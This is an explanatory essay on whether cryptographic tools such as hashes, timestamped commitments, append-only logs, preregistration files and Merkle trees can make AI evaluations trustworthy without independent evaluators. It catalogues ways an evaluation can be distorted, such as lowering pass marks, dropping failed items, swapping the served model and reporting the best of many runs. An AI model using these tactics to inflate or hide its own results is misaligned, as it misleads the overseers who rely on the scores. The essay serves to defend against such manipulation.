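# Can tamper-evident procedures substitute for institutional independence in AI evaluation?

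## What outsiders are asked to trust in an AI evaluation

An AI evaluation is a test of an AI system whose results outsiders rely on. Customers use these results to choose between products, and governments have begun to write evaluations into law. AI companies run many of the tests themselves. Outside evaluators run others, but many of these evaluators are lab-affiliated, meaning they depend for money, access, staff or permission to publish on the company whose systems they test. Readers can seldom repeat a test, so they have to judge the report in other ways. They may consider who the evaluator is, what ties it has, and whether its procedures would leave a visible trace of any changes made along the way.

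In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a group of six people funded by an AI company reports that the company's newest model scored 85 per cent on a private test of 200 questions. The group has good reason to keep the questions private, because a model trained on them could repeat the answers. But a reader who accepts the score must also take much else on trust.

### Six steps and eight manipulations

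The group chose a question about the model, assembled test items, obtained the model, ran it on the items, scored the answers and wrote a report. At each step, something could have happened that a reader could not detect from the final number.

The reader assumes that the group running the evaluation decided what would count as a good score before it saw any scores. A group that first sets the mark of a competent system at 90 per cent, then lowers it to 80 after the run, is *moving the pass mark*. The reader also assumes that the question was worth asking and that the group tried hard to answer it. *Choosing an easy question or making a weak effort* can push a result in either direction. A company that sells a coding assistant wants a high score, and easy tasks will produce one. A company whose model might help somebody build a weapon wants a low score, and an evaluator who gives the model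 poor prompts, no tools and a single attempt will probably get one. Specialists call the effort to draw out a model's best performance elicitation, and an evaluator can do it weakly without making a false statement.

*Changing test items* is easy to do and to excuse. Suppose the model answered 160 of the 200 questions correctly, or 80 per cent. If the group then removes twelve of the forty failures as badly worded, the score becomes 160 out of 188, or 85 per cent. Some test questions really are badly worded, so an outsider cannot treat every deletion as cheating. *Leaking the test* means that the developer obtains questions or answers and, deliberately or by accident, trains the model on them. An evaluator who sends private questions through the developer's online service puts them on the developer's computers. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025)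 makes the related point that outsiders can hardly fully trust an evaluator's independence or results when the evaluator's work is not protected from view.

Readers also assume that the evaluator tested the system the public will use. The company could make this false by *swapping the model*, for example by serving the evaluator a stronger version under the same name, or one with stricter filters. An evaluator who can only send and receive text has few ways to notice.

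During the run, an engineer might give the model a hint when it gets stuck, or somebody might correct ten of the answers afterwards. Either would be *adding human help or altering outputs*, and ten corrected answers would be enough to turn 80 per cent into 85. *Running many times and reporting the best* gets there without touching an answer. If the model has an 80 per cent chance on every question, a single run of 200 questions reaches 85 per cent only about 4 per cent of the time. The best of twenty runs reaches it with a probability of nearly 60 per cent. (Real questions differ in difficulty, which narrows the spread between runs, so this is an upper estimate.)

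When scoring answers requires judgement, the group can loosen what it counts as correct after reading the model's answers, which is a subtler version of the moving pass mark. Readers of the published report also assume that the group has not held back a less flattering one. *Withholding a finished result* is the hardest of the eight to see from outside. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding.

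Fuller reporting helps with part of this. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), sets out disclosures that would let readers judge an evaluation's limits and, where feasible, let other evaluators replicate it, but the disclosures come from the same six people who produced the score.

### What independence consists of

The traditional answer is to use an evaluator with no reason to do any of these things. An evaluator is institutionally independent when the company it tests cannot reward, punish, select or silence it. This independence has five parts, and an evaluator can have some without the others.

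Most obviously, outsiders are asked to trust that money hasn't influenced the findings. In September 2026 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation groups, published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies. It would rule out evaluators that a leading AI company owns or governs, evaluators that do other significant business with such a company, and any payment that depends on the findings. The signatories also want funding to continue after an unflattering result.

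An evaluator with its own money can still depend on the company for access to models, data and computing power. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) separate design authority (the power to decide what to test and how) from infrastructure authority (control over the compute, data, funding and model access the test needs). Among the twelve African evaluation projects they examined, those with design authority but without infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. They coded free computing credits as only partial control.

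Independence of staff means the people doing the work have no shares in the company, no recent job there and no job offer from it. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move in either direction between industry and auditing. Selection concerns who picks the evaluator. A company that picks its own can shop around for a lenient one. The right to publish means the evaluator decides what the report contains and the company cannot veto it, but the Forum's letter allows companies a limited time to redact trade secrets, private data and security-sensitive details.

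An arrangement may meet some conditions for independence and fail others. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access much like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate, and METR will publish its results. But Anthropic chose its evaluators itself.

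Few evaluators have all five parts, mostly for practical reasons. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, point out that testing takes time, resources and privileged information, most of which the developers hold. Outside evaluations therefore typically happen because a developer agrees to them or pays for them, and the developer sets the terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that AI safety claims rest entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. That is somewhat overstated, because many outsiders test public products without asking permission, but it is true of most work that needs confidential access.

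Charity has filled some of the gap, but Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* describes philanthropic support as unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow. This partly explains why a group might have six members and a corporate sponsor. The pool of people is also small. Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces how staff and board members move between the Forum's member organisations, the AI companies and a handful of foundations. Evaluators have also had little protection against retaliation from companies they annoy. At a workshop summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), the researcher Deb Raji listed this lack of protection among the barriers that auditors face.

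Being close to the developer can also help an evaluator. The US telecommunications agency NTIA concluded in 2024 that internal evaluations were then more mature and robust than independent ones, and that a company's own assessment benefits from its access to the relevant material. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) still judged self-assessment unlikely to be sufficient. But an outsider who discards every result from an affiliated group will discard some of the best-informed ones, which raises the question of how such a group could let outsiders check its claims.

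### Hashes, commitments, timestamps and logs

Most of the available procedures rest on a few ideas from cryptography. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash, which is 64 characters long with the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, but moving one comma gives an entirely different one. Some different files must share a hash, because there are more possible files than strings, but finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, far more than any computer could make. Anyone who has the original file's hash can therefore check later whether the file has changed.

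A commitment puts the fingerprint to use. The evaluator publishes a value now and reveals the text behind it later. A good commitment is binding, in that the evaluator cannot afterwards produce a different text that fits the value, and hiding, in that nobody can work out the text from the value. A bare hash is binding but may fail to hide. If the group publishes the hash of the sentence "The pass mark is 80 per cent", a curious reader can hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which one matches. The remedy is a nonce, a long random string that the group adds to the text before hashing. In symbols the commitment is

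c = H(r ‖ m),

where m is the text, r the nonce, H the hash function and ‖ means that one string follows the other. The reader would now have to guess r as well, and a nonce of 128 random bits has 2<sup>128</sup> possible values.

Suppose that on 1 March the six-person group writes "Pass mark 80 per cent, 200 items, one run", adds a nonce and publishes the hash. The company learns nothing from the hash. On 20 March the model scores 76 per cent. On 25 March the group publishes its report, the original sentence and the nonce. Any reader can then hash the sentence and nonce together and compare the result with the hash from 1 March. If the group had quietly changed the pass mark to 75 per cent, the two hashes would not match. The group could also commit to a whole preregistration this way, meaning a dated plan of what the evaluator will test and how it will score it. *PREP-Eval v1.0* offers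 a step-by-step format for such a plan.

This scheme has two gaps. The first is that a group that publishes the hash on its own website can also alter the date there. A trusted timestamp fixes this. An outside service receives the hash, but never the text, adds the time and signs both with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can verify. The signature shows that the text existed by that moment. The second gap remains, because the signature does not show that the run came later. A group that had already tested the model in February could still commit in March to a pass mark it knew the model would clear.

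The mathematics also doesn't stop the group from making two commitments, one to 80 per cent and one to 75, and opening whichever suits it. An append-only log makes this visible if readers agree to accept only commitments that appear in it. In the simplest design, each new entry includes the hash of the previous one, so changing or deleting an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who has saved the latest hash will notice. A dishonest operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so readers need to compare what they see. The log also can't ensure that every run is entered.

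On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public, and reported that the findings do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST. Two days earlier, NIST (2026) had said it was confident in those standards. This news bears on tamper-evident records because signed timestamps and logs depend on digital signatures. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) explains that the transition replaces older signature algorithms. Plain hashes look safer, because the new signature standards use hash functions internally and a serious flaw in those functions would be hard to reconcile with the companies' assurance, but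 outsiders cannot be sure while the affected algorithms remain unnamed. An evaluator who starts keeping records now would do well to use post-quantum signatures from the outset, and to have older records timestamped again with them.

All these tools are tamper-evident, meaning they let people detect a later change but don't prevent it, much as a broken seal on a medicine bottle shows that somebody has opened it. A tamper-proof record could not be changed at all, whereas an evaluator can still delete or rewrite files it has hashed. The tools also don't check whether a record was true when it was written. The group could write "the model answered 170 questions correctly" when it had answered 160, hash the sentence, have it timestamped and enter it in a log. Every check would succeed, because nobody changed the sentence afterward. Attestation, a signed statement by hardware that a particular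 program ran on particular inputs, is meant to narrow this gap.

### Does it matter who the evaluator is?

One school of thought holds that outsiders need not trust the evaluator if its records are good enough. Irons makes the plainest case for this in *AISI evaluation can be cryptographic, not contractual*, but has a commercial interest in it, since the article promotes Mickai, a product that generates such records. Irons observes that readers of a report from the UK government's AI institute have only the institute's word that it put certain prompts to a certain model and got certain results. Irons proposes that the evaluator sign a declaration of the model version, the prompts and the scoring rule, then sign every prompt, answer and score, and link them all in a chain. A court or a later government could replay the prompts against the same version of the model and confirm the scores, so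 credibility would depend, in Irons's words, "on the arithmetic".

Relying on tamper-evident procedures instead of institutional independence is attractive because outsiders could check an evaluation as they would a calculation, without knowing who paid for it. An unknown group of six could then compete with a famous institute, and evaluators could avoid disputes over affiliation that may never be settled. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded a lot of work on AI risk. If nearly everyone competent to test these systems has ties of some kind, judging evaluators by their ties would rule out almost all of them. A milder version of the view has support from people with nothing to sell. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based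 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns against accepting high-stakes AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

Verifying a signature proves less than Irons suggests. A valid signature shows who signed a record and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the answer in the record came from the model. Replaying the prompts would provide evidence of that, but a replay needs the same version of the model, which the company usually controls, and many models give varying answers to the same prompt. The scheme therefore needs somebody with guaranteed access to the model, which is one of the parts of institutional independence it was supposed to make unnecessary.

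On the opposite view, an evaluation is credible because the evaluator has nothing to gain from the outcome. NTIA called independence crucial to public trust in the results and foundational to auditing in other fields. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) applies a strict form of this view to AEF-1, the standard for outside evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum issued in December 2025. The AEF-1 checklist includes a question about whether anyone on the evaluation staff also works for the system's provider or a direct competitor. An evaluator who left such a company last month, or is weighing a job offer from one, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman cites METR's assessment of Anthropic before the company's stock market listing, in which the form recorded "No" while one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The scientific journal *PNAS*, by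 comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

An evaluator who hopes for a job, or only for an invitation to the next evaluation, may ask a slightly gentler question or stop looking a little early without committing fraud, and perhaps without noticing. Adan and colleagues cite earlier work on the same pressure among researchers who depend on industry's infrastructure and avoid findings that might jeopardize their future access. Hashing the test plan would not reveal that a question had been softened beforehand, because a hash only shows whether the plan was changed afterward.

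But independence removes a motive to distort results without removing the means. An evaluator with no ties at all can still drop twelve awkward questions because its staff sincerely think them unfair, or lose track of a failed run, and a reader relying only on its reputation will not find out. Bak-Coleman's example links to METR's own published disclosures. The conflict came to light because METR had a procedure for recording such things, even though the checklist question was too narrow to cover it.

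The disagreement is therefore largely about which stage of the evaluation is compromised. If the group of six deleted questions after the run, a commitment to the full test file would expose the deletion, whoever was paying. But the hash check would not reveal that the group had chosen an easy test because next year's funding depends on the company, since the file would still match.

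## Fixing the question and the pass mark before the run

The easiest way for the six-person group to get a better result is to lower the pass mark after seeing the score. The group doesn't have to rerun anything, and the published report will look just like an honest one. Locking the mark before the run takes a few minutes, and free software now exists for it.

### Locking a plan with PRML

In 2026 Cüneyt Öztürk, co-founder of the software firm Studio 11, published PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest), an open file format for preregistering a test. The program falsify creates and checks PRML files.

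The evaluator starts by filling in nine required fields, shown in the sample file in *What writing the same spec in four languages taught me about YAML*: the format version, a claim identifier, the time of writing, the metric, a comparator such as "at least", the threshold, the dataset's name and hash, a random seed (a number that sets a program's random choices so that a second run can repeat them), and the name of the person making the claim. For the group of six, the most important entries would be accuracy, at least, 0.80, and the hash of the file that holds the 200 questions. The program then converts the file to canonical text, a single agreed way of writing its content. Without this step, two people could enter the same plan with the fields in a different order, or on computers that mark line endings differently, and get unrelated hashes. falsify's *Playground*, a web page for trying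 out the format, lists the main rules: a standard character encoding, field names in sorted order, one kind of line ending, and a single line break at the end. These rules are harder to get right than they sound. Öztürk wrote the software first in Python, then in three more languages, and each new version exposed a different mistake in the specification. All four versions now agree on 21 published test files, but they come from the same project, and nobody outside it has written a version yet.

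Next, falsify computes the SHA-256 hash of the canonical text. The evaluator can then date the plan by sending it to a public registry, which obtains a timestamp under RFC 3161, the internet standard for trusted timestamps. The registry can also make an entry in Rekor, a public append-only log from the open-source software-signing project Sigstore. The evaluator gets a receipt that anyone can check offline without trusting the registry.

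By default the registry publishes the whole plan, but an evaluator who wants to keep the pass mark private can publish only the hash and the timestamps. The nine required fields don't include a nonce, but the identifier that falsify generates contains up to 74 random bits. These protect a private plan from guessing as long as the evaluator uses a fresh identifier and keeps it secret.

After the run the evaluator enters the score, and falsify returns one of three verdicts. For the group of six they would work like this:

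| Pass mark recorded before the run | Pass mark in the file now | Score entered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 85% | PASS |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | FAIL |
| 80% | 75% | 76% | TAMPERED |

A TAMPERED verdict does not prove tampering, since correcting a typo in the dataset's name would also produce it. The score is whatever the person running the test types in, as falsify's documentation states, so a PASS shows only that the number entered meets a threshold that has not changed.

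The project has applied the method to itself, registering a prediction that the specification would attract at least three outside contributors within 14 days. By 22 May 2026 it had attracted none, and the project published the failure. The documentation also links to a test of SynthID-Text, an open-source watermark for AI-written text. The testers hashed and timestamped six pass marks on 11 October 2026, before the main run, and the watermark then met them in eight of twelve outcomes. A published failure against a timestamped pass mark is fairly good evidence that nobody changed the mark, because failing would have given anyone willing to change it a reason to do so.

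### What else a language model test has to fix

The nine fields leave most of a language model test unspecified. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a much longer template, written for behavioural experiments on models but easy to apply to evaluations. Researchers would record the exact model version and the date of access, since providers can change a model without changing its name. They would copy the prompts word for word, because small changes in wording can shift the answers. When another model does the marking, they would fix its version and instructions too.

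The table applies this to the group of six, with a few entries that any test of a model with tools would need.

| Decision | Example entry in the group's plan | Among PRML's required fields? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, route and dates of access | No |
| Test items | Hash of the file of 200 questions | Yes |
| Prompts | Full text, including standing instructions and worked examples | No |
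| Settings | Randomness, maximum answer length, time limit | Seed only |
| Tools | Calculator allowed, web search off | No |
| Attempts | One per question, plus one rerun if the connection fails | No |
| Grader | Marking script, or version and prompt of the marking model | Name of metric only |
| Exclusions | Refusals and unreadable answers count as wrong | No |
| Stopping rule | All 200 questions, one run, no scores seen before the end | No |
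| Pass mark | At least 80 per cent | Yes |

Some of these entries can matter more than the pass mark. Suppose the model has a 76 per cent chance of answering any question correctly, and the group quietly allows a second try whenever the first answer is wrong. If the second try is independent and has the same chance, the expected score is 1 − 0.24<sup>2</sup>, or about 94 per cent, so the group can expect to clear an 80 per cent pass mark without lowering it. Similarly, without a stopping rule fixed in advance, a group that watches the score during the run can stop at question 140 during a lucky stretch and report the result as if it had always planned to ask 140 questions.

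The *falsify-inspect* add-on closes a little of this gap by adding the model version and the number of questions to the locked fields. It works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source testing framework. Evaluators would still have to record prompts, tools and attempts elsewhere.

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, divides an evaluation into six phases. At the end of the third, before collecting any data, the evaluator submits a preregistration to a timestamped repository. By then the plan should contain the purpose of the evaluation, the system to test, the success criteria, the available resources and likely risks, the choice of methods and the reasons for it, the planned analysis and a timetable. In the last phase, the evaluator writes a report that explains every departure from the plan.

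PRML records a precise threshold but no reason for it. PREP-Eval calls for reasons throughout, but its task list doesn't spell out entries such as the number of attempts or the treatment of refusals, so whoever writes the method and analysis sections has to remember to include them. The two complement each other, so the group could write a PREP-Eval plan, add the entries in the table, hash the whole document with a nonce and have the hash timestamped. It could then use a PRML file for the one comparison that software can check.

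Plans also have to allow for what researchers learn in trial runs. A group that tries its questions on a few models may find that they are all too easy, and under a rigid plan it would still have to run a useless test. Vaccaro proposes registering the decision rule along with the plan. For instance, the group could commit to switching to harder questions from a reserve set if accuracy in the trial run exceeds 90 per cent. She would also have researchers disclose how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Discarding fifteen prompts isn't evidence of misconduct, but a reader who knows about it can see that the remaining prompt may have been the one that gave the most favourable results.

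The reporting checklist in *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) includes one public plan before anyone builds the evaluation and another before anyone runs it. The first plan bears on the choice of question, because by the time a test is finished, someone has already decided how hard it will be. The two plans can't make the question a good one, but an outsider could compare the finished test with its stated aim.

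### Ten ways to score the same answers

Suppose the model would, over the long run, answer just under 75 per cent of such questions correctly. It should fail a test with an 80 per cent pass mark, but it still has about a 5 per cent chance of answering 160 or more of the 200 questions correctly by luck. Many readers would accept that risk of a false pass.

But the group may have ten defensible ways to turn answers into a score. It could count refusals as wrong or leave them out, accept answers that are nearly right, drop ambiguous questions, use a different marking model, and so on. If each method has a 5 per cent chance of a false pass and the methods are independent, the chance that all ten avoid one is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.60. The chance of at least one false pass is therefore

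1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40.

A group that tries all ten methods and reports only the best result raises the risk from 5 per cent to 40 per cent without reporting a false number. With twenty methods, the risk would be 64 per cent.

The ten methods' results are probably not independent, because all ten would use the same 200 answers and so would tend to pass or fail together. The risk of at least one false pass would be 5 per cent if the methods always agreed and 50 per cent if no two false passes ever coincided. The real figure lies somewhere between, and a reader can't estimate it without knowing what the group tried. Some choices also bias the score upward. For example, if refusals would otherwise count as wrong, leaving them out can raise the score but never lower it.

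Registering one method in advance brings the risk of a false pass back to 5 per cent. A group that wants to use all ten can register them all and set a stricter pass mark for each. If each method has a 0.5 per cent chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass can't exceed 5 per cent, whether or not the methods are independent.

Vaccaro shows how much such choices can change a result. She simulated experiments on anchoring, the tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it, under 2,430 combinations of model, instructions, question content, treatment of outliers and other choices. Some combinations gave strong anchoring, some gave none, and some gave the reverse. A researcher could pick three models that agreed and present the agreement as proof that the finding was robust. The simulation shows that researchers could find the result they wanted by searching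 the combinations, but it doesn't measure how often they do this.

### Late plans, vague plans and rival plans

A timestamped plan may still have been written after the run, and the tool falsify prints a warning about this when it verifies a receipt. A secret run before registration may take an hour with a language model, while one with human subjects could take months and a lot of money.

Horton and colleagues, economists whom Vaccaro quotes, doubted that preregistration had much to offer when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that cheap experiments make it more necessary, because cost no longer discourages people from trying one version after another. Her argument about need is the stronger one, but low cost also makes a plan easier to fake. Her template includes a signed statement that data collection has not begun, which makes getting caught more serious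 but no more likely. Carro and colleagues suggest opening the plan to comments. A group that has secretly finished its run can't easily agree when a reviewer asks for a different prompt, so even small compulsory changes discourage running the experiment first.

Even a plan written before the run can leave the group room to choose how to score the result if its wording is vague. Suppose the model answers 152 of 200 questions correctly, gets 38 wrong and refuses to answer 10. It scores 76 per cent on all 200 questions, but exactly 80 per cent if the group leaves out the refusals and divides by 190. A PRML file that gives the metric only as "accuracy" allows both calculations, so the group could enter 0.80 and receive a PASS without changing a byte of the plan or the question file.

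People write vague plans even when they mean well. In *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica describes how she and her co-authors watched six doctoral students in machine learning preregister a prediction task. Several needed reminders to be specific about their metrics and how they would transform the data. When asked what they would have done about a disappointing test score, three described steps that could have invalidated the result, such as adjusting the model and testing it again on the same data, even though the researchers had just explained the purpose of preregistration. Six students are too few to estimate how common this is, but the observation fits her conclusion that preregistration remains "an honor system" and works best for people who want help not fooling themselves.

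Finally, a group that registers ten plans in private and reveals only the most convenient one brings the risk of a false pass back to around 40 per cent. The tool *falsify-inspect* doesn't oblige anyone to publish every claim they register, according to its documentation. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) point out in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* that academic registries offer some protection. AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and the Open Science Framework requires plans to become public after an embargo. A registry that holds only hashes can't detect near-duplicates, because two plans that differ by one digit have unrelated hashes. Readers would need a count of all the plans a group had registered, much as they need a count of all its runs.

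### Registering before the model is out

Thomas and colleagues also address the problem of late plans. The researcher settles the method on existing models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs the analysis on the first qualifying model released. The researcher can't have secretly tried the method on a model that was not yet available. The rule has to be precise enough for a stranger to apply, so it should specify the model families, limits such as a price or a minimum benchmark score, and what happens if a new family appears or a model gives unusable answers.

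They developed this for researchers who use language models to label data and may be tempted to adjust the prompt until the labels support a hypothesis. This is a form of p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one gives the desired result. They tested how well it protects against this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In the first, models judged whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, was written by a human or AI. A method counted as misleading if it labelled at least 3 per cent as AI-written. In the second, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and picked the day with fewer calories. The true split was about even, and a method counted as misleading if it picked the second day at least 53 per cent of the time.

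The researchers tested eleven methods, each a combination of prompt and settings, on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In the review task, 23 pairings of a model with a method were misleading, and in 17 of those the same method did not mislead on the next model. In the diary task this happened in 32 of 44. The researchers then registered the whole procedure in advance, as they recommend, on 25 March 2026. xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, six days later. Of the seven methods that had misled on the previous model, only one misled on Grok 4.20.

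A registered plan makes departures from it visible, as that last comparison shows. The previous model was GPT 5.4, which came out shortly before the registration and was not on the registered list of earlier models. Thomas and colleagues disclose this in a footnote. Because they published every result, a reader can redo the comparison with GPT 5.3 Chat, the latest model on the list. Five methods had misled on that model and none did on Grok 4.20, so the departure did not make the result look better.

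The headline percentages are easy to overrate. In the diary task, roughly a quarter of all usable pairings crossed the 53 per cent line, regardless of how the method had done before. Of the 44 methods that had crossed it once, 12 crossed it again, about the same share. Registration therefore removed nearly all the advantage of searching, but left about a one in four chance of a misleading result because the line was so close to an even split. A conventional statistical test would have set it at 59 per cent. In the review task, misleading methods carried over about a quarter of the time, twice the general rate of about 12 per cent, so some of them exploited a lasting weakness.

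The stronger evidence is that newer models could still produce misleading results. Across the two tasks, five pairings were misleading on Grok 4.20, and a researcher free to search would have found one. Four of the six models released after the registration had at least one misleading pairing. The protection also held up reasonably well against a calculating researcher. If the researcher had registered whichever method had misled most strongly or most often, at least 60 per cent of attempts would still have failed on the next model. The median wait was only about ten days.

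The idea has two limits for an evaluator. First, a customer or government that wants to know about a particular model can't accept an answer about the next one. Second, the guarantee depends on the evaluator having no access before the release, and many lab-affiliated evaluators have early access. A group that received the model three weeks early could run its test, register a plan to suit the results, and point to a timestamp that predates the public launch. Its plan would have to predate the handover, and the company would have to confirm the handover date.

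### How many evaluators preregister

Official advice is moving toward writing down evaluation criteria in advance. NIST's January 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations compares this to scientific preregistration. It is less clear how many evaluators do it, and the two available counts both need qualifying.

Reuel and colleagues built a system that gathers public evaluation records in one place, and reported that the field for a link to a preregistration was filled in for none of 635 benchmarks. The documentation of falsify cites this result as evidence of the problem, but the count would probably have been close to zero even if many evaluators had preregistered. The system draws its evaluation records and benchmark descriptions from two other databases, neither of which has a field for preregistration. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately left commitments made before a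 run out of the system, because they thought these belonged in separate registries. Some evaluators do preregister. Carro and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute said in 2024 that it uses preregistration.

Öztürk made the other count himself by reading all 29 case studies from the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a scheme in which Singapore's government asks participants to publish the thresholds they use to interpret results. He concluded that in three of them a reader could work out the rule for telling a good result from a bad one, and that only one stated an explicit number. He has published his classifications so that others can dispute them, but they are one reader's judgement, and his company sells acceptance records based on PRML. The count also covers only whether the case studies disclose a pass mark. A company could have fixed one beforehand and left it out of a short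 public summary.

An assurance firm made roughly this objection to Öztürk, telling him that its assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If the client and the tester both hold a signed copy of the plan, neither can change it without the other noticing, so a hash adds little for them. It is more useful to outsiders, who have no copy and might suspect the two of changing the plan together.

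Both counts are compatible with preregistration being rare, and nothing suggests that it is common. Even the six worked examples in *PREP-Eval v1.0*, which range from a search for prompts that make GPT-3 state falsehoods to a choice between two face recognition systems, are mostly reconstructions. Carro and colleagues applied the protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical case, so the examples show how to fill in the form but can't show whether doing so restrains evaluators.

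### What registration did in medicine

Medicine has decades of experience with fixing the question and the pass mark in advance. In the United States, researchers have been able to register trials on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov since 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease that the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute had funded. To be included, a trial needed direct costs above $500,000 a year and a primary outcome of cardiovascular risk, disease or death. The primary outcome is the single result on which a trial's designers agree to judge the treatment, so it corresponds to the pass mark in an AI evaluation.

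Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, all registered, only two (8 per cent) did. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a drop, but the study compared two periods and was not an experiment. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an advantage, and researchers may already have found the most effective drugs. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations, because the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry co-funding made no difference.

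Another of their findings points more directly to registration. Twelve of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the earlier rate. This doesn't prove that the earlier investigators chose their outcomes that way, but it does show that there were significant results to choose from, as the scoring calculation suggests.

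If registration caused the drop, it presumably did so because investigators expected somebody to notice if they switched outcomes. Kaplan and Irvin's design can't show what happens when nobody checks. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested that in *COMPare*. They compared the outcomes reported in all 67 trials published in five leading medical journals over six weeks with those in each trial's registry entry or protocol. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change.

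The average trial correctly reported 76 per cent of its planned primary outcomes and 55 per cent of its secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes without saying they were new. The team judged that 58 of the 67 papers needed a correction and wrote to the journals about each. The journals published 23 letters, after a median delay of 99 days. Not all the discrepancies were attempts to mislead, and some editors and authors disputed the team's standard. But the journals published most of the discrepancies unmarked, even though the plans were public and the journals had expert editors and reviewers.

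The two studies are compatible. A public plan can restrain careful investigators on the one outcome everyone watches, while dozens of smaller changes go through because nobody is responsible for checking them. An AI evaluator whose timestamped plan nobody reads is in much the same position. PRML improves on a medical registry in one respect, because software checks the threshold automatically, but a person still has to check the prompts, attempts, exclusions and marking rules against the report.

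That comparison takes little work by the standards of AI evaluation. It requires the plan, the report and the run's records, but no access to the model and no specialised computing equipment, so even a group that depends on an AI company could ask an outsider to do it. The group should name that person in the plan and agree beforehand where the findings will appear, because journals never published 35 of the 58 letters that Goldacre and colleagues wrote.

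## Sealing the test set

The group's plan includes a hash of the question file. Readers can check that hash only if the group publishes all 200 questions, and developers could then train later models on them. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, gives an example of what exposure may do: GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones. The group therefore needs a seal that it can open one question at a time.

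### A tree of four items

The usual tool is a Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, which combines many hashes into one. Suppose the test has only four items, each consisting of a question, its answer and the rule for marking it. The group gives every item its own nonce, r1 to r4, and hashes each item with its nonce:

A = H(r1 ‖ item 1), B = H(r2 ‖ item 2), C = H(r3 ‖ item 3), D = H(r4 ‖ item 4).

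It then hashes these values in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

X = H(A ‖ B), Y = H(C ‖ D), root = H(X ‖ Y).

The group publishes the root along with the number of items and has both timestamped. The count stops the group from sealing 300 questions and later presenting the most convenient 200 as the test.

Suppose item 3 asks for the product of 17 and 23, and the answer is 391. To open item 3, the group reveals it along with the nonce r3 and the values D and X. A reader hashes the item with r3 to get C, then C with D to get Y, then X with Y. If the result matches the published root, item 3 was in the test from the start. If the group had changed the answer to 401 after the run, the reader would get a different C, and so a different Y and root. The reader learns nothing about the other three items, because D and X are only hashes. To open the whole test, the group publishes all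 four items and nonces, and readers rebuild the tree.

With 200 items, opening one takes eight extra hashes instead of two. For a test this small, a group could also publish a plain list of 200 hashes, which does the same job with simpler software. A tree is more useful when a test has thousands of items or the seal has to fit into a single field of a plan.

### Answers that outsiders can guess

Test answers are often as easy to guess as a pass mark, and a company that served the model for the run already has the questions. Without a nonce, it could find a whole-number answer below one million in at most a million guesses, which would take about a second on an ordinary laptop. Each item needs its own nonce because opening an item reveals its nonce, and if all the items shared one, the company could then guess the other answers.

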